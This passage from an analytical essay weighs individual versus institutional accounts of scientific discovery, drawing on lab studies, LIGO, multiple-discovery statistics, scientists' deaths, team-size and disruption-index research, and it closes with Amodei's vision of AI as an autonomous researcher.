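Analogies were also common, but rarely the kind in famous stories of discovery, such as the physicist Ernest Rutherford comparing the atom to the solar system. Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings. Forty compared things within one organism, 57 compared different organisms, and only two came from outside biology, both used to explain a point. For example, a biologist wondering what a gene does might look for a similar gene in another species and guess that it does the same job. More distant analogies may still matter at rare, important moments, and Goldwater et al. (2021)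 note that the history of science has many examples of them leading to new insights.

Dunbar was also recording when one laboratory made a discovery. A researcher had been studying two diseases in hamsters, one of the heart and one of the joints. The group had assumed that the immune cells responsible for each disease travel only to the organ they damage, but both kinds of cell turned up in both places. The head of the laboratory asked how this could happen, and then what the two kinds of cell had in common. The researcher answered by drawing on a colleague's experiments, and others joined in. Together they concluded that one mechanism lets the cells into an organ and a separate one starts the disease. According to Dunbar, everyone in the room shouted with excitement.

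He later asked the researcher four times, over nine months, how the discovery had come about. The researcher never mentioned the analogies or that several people had done the reasoning. Einstein's memory of his route to general relativity was also unreliable. If scientists generally forget what their colleagues contributed, memoirs and interviews will make discovery look more solitary than it was.

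Dunbar picked laboratories with outstanding reputations and did not compare them with mediocre ones, which presumably also hold meetings. He himself attributes the four laboratories' success partly to their leaders' willingness to take on risky problems. A defender of the individual account could reasonably say that the meetings worked well because exceptional people had chosen what to discuss.

### The burden of knowledge

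Science may also have become more collective because there is more to know. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, the economist Jones (2008) starts from the fact that each generation has to learn what earlier ones discovered before it can add anything. Individuals can then do less alone, whether they respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by learning a narrower field, which leaves them dependent on others for everything outside it.

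If this is right, inventors should be starting at older ages, specialising more and working in teams more often. Jones found all three trends in records of inventors and their patents. In a 2005 draft of the paper, Jones applies the same explanation to longer doctorates and growing collaboration in universities. Jones also draws a gloomy conclusion for the economy in that draft, since researchers would put ever more effort into reaching the frontier of knowledge and less into advancing it.

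Other causes could produce the same trends. Doctorates might last longer because academic jobs are scarce, and people might form teams because equipment is expensive or because funders like collaboration. The growth of teams also does not show that larger teams are more likely to make breakthroughs. Still, the burden of knowledge is a plausible reason why a scientist like Einstein might achieve less alone today than he did in 1915. That burden might not apply to an AI system trained on the literature of every field.

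### The collective brain

Joseph Henrich, who studies how cultures evolve, and his colleague Michael Muthukrishna describe a society as a "collective brain", in which new ideas depend on how many people there are and how much they learn from one another. Henrich (2009) argues that inventions come mostly from small improvements, lucky mistakes and new combinations of existing ideas, and much less from heroic genius.

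In his book *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich illustrates the value of being connected with two imaginary populations. One consists of geniuses, who each have a 1 in 10 chance of working out an invention in their lifetime but have only one friend to learn from. The other consists of sociable people whose chance is 1 in 1,000 but who have ten friends. Anyone who lacks the invention has a 50% chance of learning it from each friend who has it. If q is the share of a population that ends up with the invention, then:

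Geniuses: q = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5q

Sociable people: q = 0.001 + 0.999 × (1 − (1 − 0.5q)<sup>10</sup>)

The first equation gives 18% and the second 99.9%. Although the geniuses are a hundred times more inventive, most of them never get the invention.

This striking result concerns how inventions spread, not how often people make them. In a small society without writing, an invention that does not spread may die with its inventor. In modern science, one person can solve a problem and everyone else can read the solution, so a few extra geniuses might help more than extra friends. For science, the stronger part of the argument is that people who meet more ideas can combine more of them.

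Connections alone are not enough, because a crowd can also spread errors. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) say in *What Makes Us Smart* that scientific and other institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds" by shaping how people handle information. Institutions can also carry an idea through to a usable result. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould was killing his bacteria. More than a decade later, Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and a team at Oxford made penicillin into a medicine. Fleming, Florey and Chain shared the Nobel Prize, as an LSE article on the collective brain points out.

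### Detecting gravitational waves

The first detection of gravitational waves is a good test of the institutional account, because it confirmed a prediction Einstein had made largely by himself in 1916. Gravitational waves are ripples in spacetime produced by accelerating masses. In 1936, however, Einstein and Nathan Rosen wrote a paper arguing that the waves do not exist. The *Physical Review* sent it to a referee, Howard Robertson, who found a mistake. Einstein was offended and withdrew the paper. Robertson later explained the problem to Einstein's assistant, and Einstein had reversed the paper's conclusion by the time a new version appeared in another journal.

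Joseph Weber, an American physicist, announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium cylinders. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing, and most physicists stopped believing him.

The method that eventually worked splits a laser beam and sends it down two long arms at right angles. Mirrors send the light back, and a passing wave reveals itself by making one arm very slightly longer than the other. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two such detectors, in Louisiana and Washington State, with arms four kilometres long. The first wave it detected changed lengths by at most about one part in 10²¹:

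10⁻²¹ × 4,000 m = 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m

That is roughly a four-hundredth of the width of a proton. To measure it, LIGO's engineers and physicists had to build extremely stable lasers, nearly perfect mirrors, supports that block vibrations from the ground, and some of the largest vacuum chambers in the world. No individual had all the necessary skills, let alone the money. The US National Science Foundation spent about $1.1 billion over some forty years, even though prominent astronomers objected to the cost and, from 2002 to 2010, the original detectors found nothing.

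The collaboration also had to guard against fooling itself. In 2010 a few of its leaders secretly added a fake signal to the data. Hundreds of scientists spent months analysing it and drafted a paper before they learned it was fake. So when a real signal arrived on 14 September 2015, just after an upgrade, the first researchers to see it asked whether it was another test. The two detectors had recorded the same pattern seven milliseconds apart, and it matched what theorists had calculated for two merging black holes. The team estimated that noise would produce such a match less than once in 203,000 years. They spent five months checking before they announced the discovery, in a paper with about a thousand authors.

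LIGO only partly fits the institutional account. It relied on specialists, mutual criticism and independent checks, but it did not run itself as Polanyi recommended. In its early years, three scientists with different ideas led the project jointly and had trouble making decisions. It made much better progress after 1994, when the particle physicist Barry Barish took charge and ran it like a large engineering project, with a central plan. He also set up a wider collaboration so that scientists at other universities could contribute. Polanyi had deliberately left government and industrial laboratories out of his argument, and a project on this scale probably needs a director.

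A defender of the individual account would point to the 2017 Nobel Prize in Physics, awarded to Barish, Rainer Weiss and Kip Thorne. In 1972, long before the collaboration existed, Weiss wrote a report that worked out how a laser detector could succeed. He listed the main kinds of noise that could hide a signal, from ground vibrations to the random motion of molecules, and estimated the size of each. Thorne, a theorist, showed what kinds of signal to expect and persuaded his university, Caltech, to enter the field. On this view, the thousand authors carried out a plan made by a handful of far-sighted people. Barish's role supports both accounts, because his exceptional talent was for building an institution.

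The prize is weak evidence of who mattered, though, since the Nobel committee can honour at most three people. Ronald Drever, who had led the project with Weiss and Thorne and contributed important parts of the design, died a few months before the award. Other people besides Weiss also thought of using lasers. Two Soviet physicists had suggested it in 1962, and a former student of Weber's built a small working version around the time of Weiss's report, so somebody else might well have developed the idea if Weiss had not.

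LIGO confirmed the waves Einstein had already predicted, as the defender could point out, but it also showed that pairs of black holes, each about thirty times as massive as the Sun, exist and collide. Einstein's theory allows for such pairs, but nobody could have learned from the equations alone that they exist.

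## Would someone else have made the discovery?

The laser detector for gravitational waves might well have been developed without Rainer Weiss. If most discoveries are like this, individual scientists are replaceable and the institutional account is largely right. Different people should then often make the same discovery independently, and science should lose little when a leading scientist dies early. Researchers have looked for both effects.

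### Lists of multiple discoveries

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection. Sociologists call such cases multiple discoveries, or multiples, and a discovery with only one known discoverer a singleton. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 multiples collected from histories of science and technology.

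Robert Merton published a study in 1961, based on work with Elinor Barber, of 264 multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one scientist. Most had two discoverers, but two had nine. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, says the evidence is easy to find in scientists' letters, diaries, notebooks and biographies. He thinks scholars neglected it because quarrels over who came first are embarrassing. One biographer described the surgeon William Halsted as indifferent to priority, and some twenty pages later quoted a letter in which Halsted claimed to have been five or six years ahead of a rival.

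Merton also argued that singletons are the exceptions that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", and gives his example of Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished that others later rediscovered. On this view, most singletons would have become multiples if the first discoverer had not published. The historian Brooke mentions one of Merton's more plausible arguments, that scientists would hardly worry so much about priority if nobody else could beat them to a result.

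Almost nothing could count as evidence against this hypothesis, because when only one person makes a discovery, its defenders can always say that others would have made it if they had not been forestalled. The lists of multiple discoveries do not show what share of all discoveries were multiples, because their compilers collected only multiples. Merton allowed that a discovery is inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had identified. Historians seldom know how many people tried and failed to solve a problem, even when they know who solved it.

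Merton still believed in genius. He proposed that a genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who together would eventually have made the same discoveries. By his count, the physicist Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, which he shared with 30 other people. If that is right, replacing Kelvin would have taken many scientists.

### Did they discover the same thing?

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, raised a different objection in 1959. He examined one of the most impressive multiples, the conservation of energy, the principle that energy changes form but never appears or disappears. Kuhn named twelve people who had grasped an essential part of it by about 1850. Four of them, including James Joule and Julius Robert Mayer, stated a general principle and supported it with numbers. Four engineers and physicists held that heat and mechanical work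 convert into each other at a fixed rate. The rest, among them Michael Faraday, believed more loosely that heat, electricity and motion were all expressions of a single force. Kuhn concluded that the twelve had found different pieces of the theory rather than made the same discovery. Physicists soon put the pieces together, and later readers saw the finished theory in the work of all twelve.

This is a good objection to counting energy conservation as one discovery made twelve times, but a weaker objection to the idea that scientists are replaceable. The pieces came together quickly, and several people had most of them, so physics would probably have reached energy conservation without Joule.

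Two discoveries can also look different but establish the same result. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) gives the example of the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing. In 1936 Church used a notation for functions to show that no mechanical procedure can decide whether any given mathematical statement is provable. Turing independently reached the same conclusion by describing an imaginary machine. Either man's work alone would have given logic this result. However, Turing's machine also gave later researchers a much more vivid picture of what a computer is, which Church's notation would not have provided.

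Whether someone else would have made a discovery depends partly on how broadly one describes it. Wallace could have replaced Darwin as the discoverer of natural selection, but he had not spent twenty years collecting the evidence that filled *On the Origin of Species*.

### How many multiples would chance produce?

Dean Keith Simonton, whose formula for creativity appeared earlier, has also tried to explain multiples mathematically. Simonton thinks chance is the main cause of scientific creativity, while logic, genius and the spirit of the times help or hinder it.

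Suppose that n scientists work on a problem independently and that μ of them solve it on average, so that each has a chance of μ/n. The probability that exactly k of them succeed is the number of ways to choose k scientists from n, multiplied by the chance that those k succeed and the others fail:

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × (μ/n)<sup>k</sup> × (1 − μ/n)<sup>n−k</sup>

If n is large and k is small, n!/(n − k)! is very close to n<sup>k</sup>, which cancels the n<sup>k</sup> in the second factor. The last factor is very close to e<sup>−μ</sup>. What remains is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur:

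P(k) = μ<sup>k</sup> e<sup>−μ</sup> / k!

With 100 scientists who each have a 1% chance, μ is 1. The formula then gives a 37% chance that nobody makes the discovery, a 37% chance that one person does and a 26% chance that two or more do. Of the discoveries that somebody makes, 26 out of 63, or about 42%, are multiples. Other values of μ give very different results:

| Average number of discoverers (μ) | Nobody | One person | Two or more | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
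|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

When μ is 1, scientists miss more than a third of the discoveries within their reach, so discoveries are not inevitable. They do not depend on one genius either, because if the first person to make each discovery had never lived, others would still have made 42% of them. For discoveries to be nearly certain, μ would have to be about 3, and then singletons would be rare.

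As a rough check, the table below compares the 264 cases on Merton's list with what the formula predicts for 264 multiples when μ is 1.

| Number of discoverers | Merton's cases | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | Fewer than 1 |

The model predicts the number of small groups well but underestimates the number of large ones. Li and colleagues found the same excess of large groups in Merton's list, in a list of 1,434 multiples that Simonton used, in records of protein structures and in their own collection of influential papers. One likely reason is that μ varies between discoveries. The model assumes that every discovery is equally easy to make, but some problems attract many researchers and others attract none. Historians are also more likely to notice a discovery that nine people made than one that two people made.

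Another doubtful assumption in the model is that scientists work without knowing about each other's work. In practice, people often drop a problem when they hear that somebody has solved it, which turns would-be multiples into singletons. The lists also contain only multiples, so the 37% figure for discoveries that nobody makes is an extrapolation from them.

Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. In their own collection, they treated papers as versions of one discovery if each displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later scientists tended to cite the new paper without the old one. Two papers can do that without reporting the same finding. More importantly, finding several discoverers for some breakthroughs does not show that the others would have had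 a second discoverer.

### Ordinary findings and important ones

To learn how common multiples are, researchers have to start from all discoveries, not from a list of multiples. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Clancy, reviews several attempts to do this. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If people were on average halfway through their projects, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit their results in a shared database before publication, which makes overlapping work easy to see. Two or more teams had independently worked on the same or a closely related protein in 2.9% of cases.

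These figures cover only discoveries made at nearly the same time. Clancy uses them to estimate how long a missed discovery would stay missed. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is 2% to 3% each year, the chance that nobody publishes it in twenty years is 54% to 67% (0.97<sup>20</sup> to 0.98<sup>20</sup>). The calculation assumes that the annual chance never changes, though it might well rise as related discoveries make the idea more obvious.

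Important ideas are probably more likely to be discovered by someone else. Papers on proteins that more than one team worked on received an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for papers on other proteins. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, the chance that it stays undiscovered for twenty years is only 12%. Clancy concludes that the main lines of science would survive the loss of almost any discoverer but that many of the details would not.

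He worries more about a third kind of discovery, whose importance nobody can see in advance. Few people look for these, so if one researcher gives up, the next may not come along for decades. Such discoveries may depend on particular individuals, since it may take an unusual person to pursue an idea that everyone else considers unpromising.

Wars and political divisions provide a rough test of whether scientists who cannot learn of each other's results still make the same discoveries. During the First World War, citations to papers from enemy countries fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers also grew less alike every year until the war ended, although the two sides should have kept making the same discoveries separately if those discoveries were inevitable. Soviet and American mathematicians also drifted apart during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been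 stumped by a problem for twenty years, and no American he asked could help. After the Cold War, he took it to a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on problems of that kind.

### When leading scientists die

Deaths test replaceability more directly. In *Superstar Extinction* (2008; final version 2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists in the United States who died suddenly while still active in research. The economists followed 5,267 of their co-authors, all with posts at medical schools. They matched nearly all of these co-authors with similar scientists whose eminent co-author had not died, and compared how the two groups' output changed.

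After the scientist died, the co-authors' output fell by 5% to 8%, in a count that gave more weight to papers in prominent journals. The drop became clear after three or four years, and output did not recover. Part of the drop was the loss of joint papers with the dead scientist, but the co-authors' other work suffered too.

Co-authors who worked on similar topics to the star lost more than those who did not, which suggests that they missed the star's ideas. The evidence does not support another explanation, that stars get grants and other favours for their friends, because co-authors lost no more when the star had connections to the panels that award government grants. These results support the individual account, though the effect is modest for the loss of someone in the top 5% of the profession.

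A drop in co-authors' output may not be a loss to science, because other people might take over the work. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin therefore looked at whole research topics in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). The title alludes to Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths win out because their opponents die. The study covers 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, some suddenly and others after an illness.

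For each paper from a star's laboratory in the last five years of the star's life, the economists used a database to find other papers on the same topic. A paper on yeast by the biologist Ira Herskowitz, for example, had 72 such neighbours. Each set of neighbours counted as a small subfield, for a total of 3,076. For comparison, the economists built 31,142 subfields in the same way around similar papers by stars who were still alive.

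| Papers in the subfield by | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| The star's former co-authors | −20.7% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% |
| Both groups together | +5.2%, too uncertain to distinguish from no change |

The smaller percentage represents more papers than the larger one because former co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers. All of these figures exclude the star's own papers.

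The additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Most came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive. They addressed its central topics but drew on newer research and seldom cited the star. Azoulay and colleagues think these outsiders had more likely been reluctant to compete with such a dominant figure than deliberately kept out, since only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on grant panels and another three had edited journals. The influx was greatest in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star.

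These results fit neither account well. Research on the topic continued without the star and may even have improved, so the field did not depend on one person. But the newcomers brought in other ideas and moved the subfield in a new direction instead of making the star's discoveries. A leading scientist seems to have a considerable effect on which discoveries a field makes and perhaps little effect on how many.

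The stars in this study were 61 years old on average when they died, so most had probably done their best-known work already. The study cannot show what would have happened if Einstein had died before starting work on general relativity. The economists also warn against applying their findings outside the life sciences, where fields may be organised differently.

### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities. Some departments lost nobody, while Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians. The economist Fabian Waldinger realised that these differences had little to do with how well each department had been doing, and has used them to study the effects of suddenly losing scientists.

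*Peer Effects in Science* (2012) examined the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts. They published no less after losing colleagues in their own department, even outstanding ones. This need not conflict with the American findings, because colleagues in the same department often work on different subjects, and in *Superstar Extinction* the co-authors whose output fell most were those who shared the star's interests.

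Students fared worse. *Quality Matters* (2010) compares doctoral students in mathematics whose departments had lost many good professors with students elsewhere. A one-standard-deviation increase in faculty quality, a typical difference between departments, raised a student's chance of later becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points.

Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the dismissals with the wartime bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect persisted for decades, while losing the same share of its buildings reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department eventually recovered. Losing star scientists did the most harm, partly because they attract other good scientists.

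People were therefore harder to replace than buildings. But Waldinger measured the loss to German departments, and many of the dismissed scientists continued their research in Britain or the United States, so the loss to science as a whole must have been smaller. The finding also supports the institutional account in one respect, because much of what a department lost with its star scientists was their ability to train and attract others.

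### How much sooner

When a person or an AI system makes a discovery that someone else would eventually have made, the contribution is to have made it earlier. Suppose an AI system finds a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year. If human researchers would have found the drug ten years later, the system has saved about 100,000 lives. If a rival laboratory would have found it six months later, the system has saved about 5,000.

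Clancy's figures give a rough idea of the delays. If other people have a 10% chance of making a discovery each year, the average wait is ten years, and if they have a 2.5% chance, it is forty. An AI system may therefore save more time on a neglected question than on a famous one that many people are already working on, although each year saved on the famous one may be worth more.

The competitor may also be another AI. If several companies give similar models the same problems, each discovery might come only weeks or months before another company's model would have made it, even if humans alone would have needed decades. The models would then share the credit for saving those decades, with very little of it due to whichever one finished first.

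## Do small or large teams make breakthroughs?

Another way to compare the two accounts is to look at how many people worked on each breakthrough. People working alone or in very small teams should make more than their share of breakthroughs if these depend on exceptional individuals, while larger teams should do better if breakthroughs depend on shared knowledge and divided labour.

### Teams get more citations

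In 2007, three researchers at Northwestern University measured the growth of teams using records of 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million US patents. They counted any paper with more than one author as teamwork. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years. Expensive equipment cannot be the only reason, because teams' share of mathematics papers also rose, from 19% to 57%. The burden of knowledge, which pushes researchers to specialise, may be another reason.

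Team papers also received more citations. In science and engineering, they had 1.7 times as many as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. Excluding self-citations reduced the advantage only slightly. In the 1950s, a solo author was more likely than a team to write one of the most cited papers. By the end of the period, a team paper was 6.3 times more likely than a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations.

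Teams' higher citation counts may not mean that they make more breakthroughs. A paper can collect thousands of citations for a convenient method or a thorough set of measurements without changing the direction of its field.

### The disruption index

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed a measure in 2017 that tries to separate work that replaces earlier research from work that builds on it. If a paper makes its predecessors obsolete, later authors should cite it and stop citing the papers it drew on. The disruption index of a paper is:

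D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and c is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. If a is 9, b is 3 and c is 8, then D is (9 − 3)/20, or 0.3, which makes the paper mildly disruptive. Scores range from −1 to 1. Researchers call papers with negative scores "developing", because later authors cite them alongside the earlier work they extend.

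James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96. The 2001 paper on the human genome, which also lists Watson as an author, scores −0.017. Most papers score close to zero, so −0.017 is low enough to put the paper in the bottom 6%.

*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) applied the disruption index to more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. The 2019 *Nature* version, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, covers 65 million. In all three kinds of work, disruption fell as teams grew. Solo authors and five-person teams were equally likely to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but solo authors were 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, while large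 teams built on recent successes.

Large teams may take on different projects, so Wu and colleagues compared papers that the same scientist wrote in teams of different sizes. About two-thirds of the effect of team size remained, and slightly less when they also controlled for topic. The effect is small in absolute terms, since ten extra team members lower a scientist's D by about 0.002.

If the same person does more disruptive work in a smaller team, that person's talent cannot explain the difference. Something about the team or the project must explain it. This fits the institutional account better than the individual account, which the finding seems at first to support.

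### Flat teams and distant ones

In one team of ten, a professor may do the thinking and direct nine assistants, while in another most members help to plan the research. In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) examined 89,575 statements by authors about who did what, drawn from four journals. They counted people who conceived, designed, supervised or wrote up the research as leaders, and calculated each team's share of leaders.

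Xu and colleagues found that flat teams, those with a higher share of leaders, combined more unusual topics and wrote more disruptive papers. Their papers received fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. These differences remained after controlling for team size and when the same person moved between flat and hierarchical teams.

If this is right, it counts against the idea of one brilliant thinker with many helpers. However, most papers have no contribution statement. For 16.4 million of them, Xu and colleagues estimated the share of leaders with a neural network, using information such as the authors' ages and previous citations. Its estimates correlated at 0.66 with the reported shares, which is good but leaves plenty of room for error. The long-term trend is also unclear. Xu and colleagues found that hierarchical teams had become more common since 1950, whereas *Not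 Just Large* (2026), which used 150,817 papers with contribution statements, found teams becoming flatter in every country it covered.

Distance may matter for a similar reason. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) compared 20 million papers by teams in one city and teams spread over several. The share of papers with a D above zero fell from 28% for teams in one place to 22% for teams more than 600 kilometres apart. Most of that gap came from differences in field, period, team size and the individual authors. After controlling for these, the shares were 20.4% and 19.5%.

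When the same scientists moved from a local team to a remote one, the chance that they helped to conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%, while their chance of performing experiments hardly changed. Lin and colleagues think that early ideas are hard to put into words and so hard to develop at a distance, which agrees with what Kevin Dunbar saw in laboratory meetings. Still, the title of their paper claims more than the data can show, because more than a fifth of all papers pass their measure, too many for it to be identifying breakthroughs.

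### Is science becoming less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk calculated the index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and reported in *Nature* that both had become much less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. According to The Economist, their finding came up in Congressional hearings and speeches by White House officials. If large teams are less disruptive, the growth in team size might have caused part of the decline.

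Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced most of the decline to missing data. If a database has lost the reference list of the paper in the example above, all twelve later papers that cite it count towards a, while b and c are zero. D then rises from 0.3 to 12/12, or 1, the score of a perfectly disruptive paper.

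The 2023 analysis included about 970,000 papers with a score of exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of the charts of the score distribution, so they were easy to miss. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline for papers almost disappeared, and the decline for patents shrank considerably. They also randomly sampled 100 papers with a score of 1 and no recorded references from an open database, and found that 93 of the originals did have references. Missing references are more common in older records, which makes older science look more disruptive.

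Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reply in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the open database is much worse than the one behind their main result. About a fifth of the critics' sample consisted of items that were not research, such as editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, which would not be expected to cite earlier research. Of the 100 papers that the critics checked by hand, 48 were also in the original database, which had recorded references for 45 of them.

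When Park and colleagues then left out every work without references, the average paper still fell by about 16 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. In a separate test on their original data, they kept these works but adjusted for them statistically, and D fell by 0.082. They point out that this is nearly as large as the gap between an average paper (0.040) and an average Nobel-winning one (0.131). The comparison makes the decline sound dramatic, but it also shows that Nobel-winning papers score only slightly higher on the index than other papers.

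*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title to say that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. Vincent Ginis, who led their research, still says that almost all of the decline disappears once the errors are corrected. He told his university, VUB in Brussels, that the 2023 study is not a reliable basis for saying science is becoming less groundbreaking, but that this does not show it is becoming more so.

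In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) raise a separate objection that would apply even if every record were perfect. They argue that the index falls because scientists publish more papers with longer reference lists. Suppose the paper in the example had cited one more source, a very popular one. If two of the nine papers that had cited only the example paper also cite this source, and so do 180 papers that had not counted before, then a is 7, b is 5 and c is 188. D drops from 0.3 to 0.01, although the paper's contribution is the same.

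*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline in disruptiveness. A few of those reporting a decline use the wording of patents, the technical features of cars or the sound of Brazilian forró music instead of citations. The list should be treated with some caution, because all three people who wrote the 2023 paper helped compile it and many of the studies use the same databases and index. There are also exceptions to the decline, such as AI research, which became more disruptive after 2014.

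The average disruption score (D) has probably fallen, though by how much is very uncertain. This need not mean fewer breakthroughs. In one set of 41 million papers, the share with a D above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Science may be producing as many breakthroughs as before, among many more ordinary papers. That would still be disappointing, given how many more scientists there are.

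### The team-size result reversed

Reference lists also affect the comparison between small and large teams, because larger teams cite more sources. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026), Huang and Xie argued that this difference explains the apparent advantage of small teams. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of solo authors, then recalculated the disruption index and found that it rose with team size.

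Huang and Xie also proposed a new measure, which calculates D separately for each reference, as if it were the only one, and averages the results. By this measure, the average score rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested the measure on six lists of recognised breakthroughs, including Nobel-winning papers. Given a random recognised paper and a random ordinary one, the new measure ranks the recognised paper higher 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the list. The original index does so 73% of the time for Nobel papers and only 26% of the time for *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year, well below the 50% expected by chance.

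Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied the same month with the example of a Nobel-winning experiment from 1995. Wolfgang Ketterle's group cooled sodium atoms until they formed a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state in which the atoms behave as a single quantum object. Another group had just done this with rubidium, and later papers usually cite both. The original index gives the sodium paper −0.55, which fits an experiment that followed a similar result. The new measure gives it +0.61 because the sodium paper scores highly against several obscure papers on ways of trapping atoms.

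A famous paper will nearly always get a high average score, because most papers cite a few well-known sources and many obscure ones. Suppose 1,000 later papers cite a famous paper, and only 100 have ever cited a particular reference in it. Even if all 100 also cite the famous paper, its score against that reference is (900 − 100)/1,000, or 0.8. High scores for famous papers may explain why the new measure identifies prizewinners so well. The measure could also favour large teams just because their papers get more citations. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) found a similar problem with the most accurate of the eight indices it tested, which added nothing once total citations were known.

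Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists. Teams, especially those of ten or more, were still more likely than solo authors to write papers in the bottom 5% of the original index. This is decent evidence that large teams develop existing work, but it does not show that small teams are more likely to disrupt it, and nobody yet has a measure that settles that question.

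### Developing work can be a breakthrough

Even a perfect disruption index would miss some breakthroughs. Lin and colleagues examined 511 Nobel-winning papers and found that 21% had negative scores on the original index. The human genome paper also counts as developing, yet it greatly changed what biologists can do. A breakthrough can confirm an old prediction or make a known idea work for the first time, and later authors then have good reason to keep citing the earlier research.

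Citation measures are more useful for comparing large groups of papers than for judging any one of them. For example, they show that teams now write most highly cited work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that great science is mainly solitary. Huang and Xie found that Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same fields and decades, though a few huge collaborations could raise the Nobel average a lot.

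The number of authors, however, is a poor guide to where the decisive idea came from. Einstein had more help with general relativity than his solo papers suggest, and few of the gravitational-wave paper's many authors had any part in the original design. Papers' statements about who conceived the research are better evidence, and they suggest that sharing that part of the work helps. Exceptional people may still matter, but this evidence counts against the view that everyone else should just carry out their plans.

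Citation measures will also be slow to show whether AI systems make breakthroughs, because the later papers they rely on take years to appear. They may become less reliable too. If AI tools make it easier to find and cite more sources, reference lists will grow and the original index will probably fall, even if discoveries stay just as disruptive.

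## AI as an autonomous researcher

If breakthroughs depend on rare talent, the small number of people who have it limits how fast science can advance. A single AI system with the same talent would end this shortage, because anyone with enough computers could run many copies of it. This is the main reason some people expect AI to make many discoveries on its own.

### A country of geniuses

The best-known description of AI as an autonomous researcher is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He imagines an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. It can work on a task for weeks and ask for clarification when it needs to. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each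 working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

His most detailed example is biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. At ten a year, five to ten years would produce the 50 to 100 discoveries that human biologists would need 50 to 100 years to make at the present rate. He expects most other progress in medicine to follow from these discoveries.

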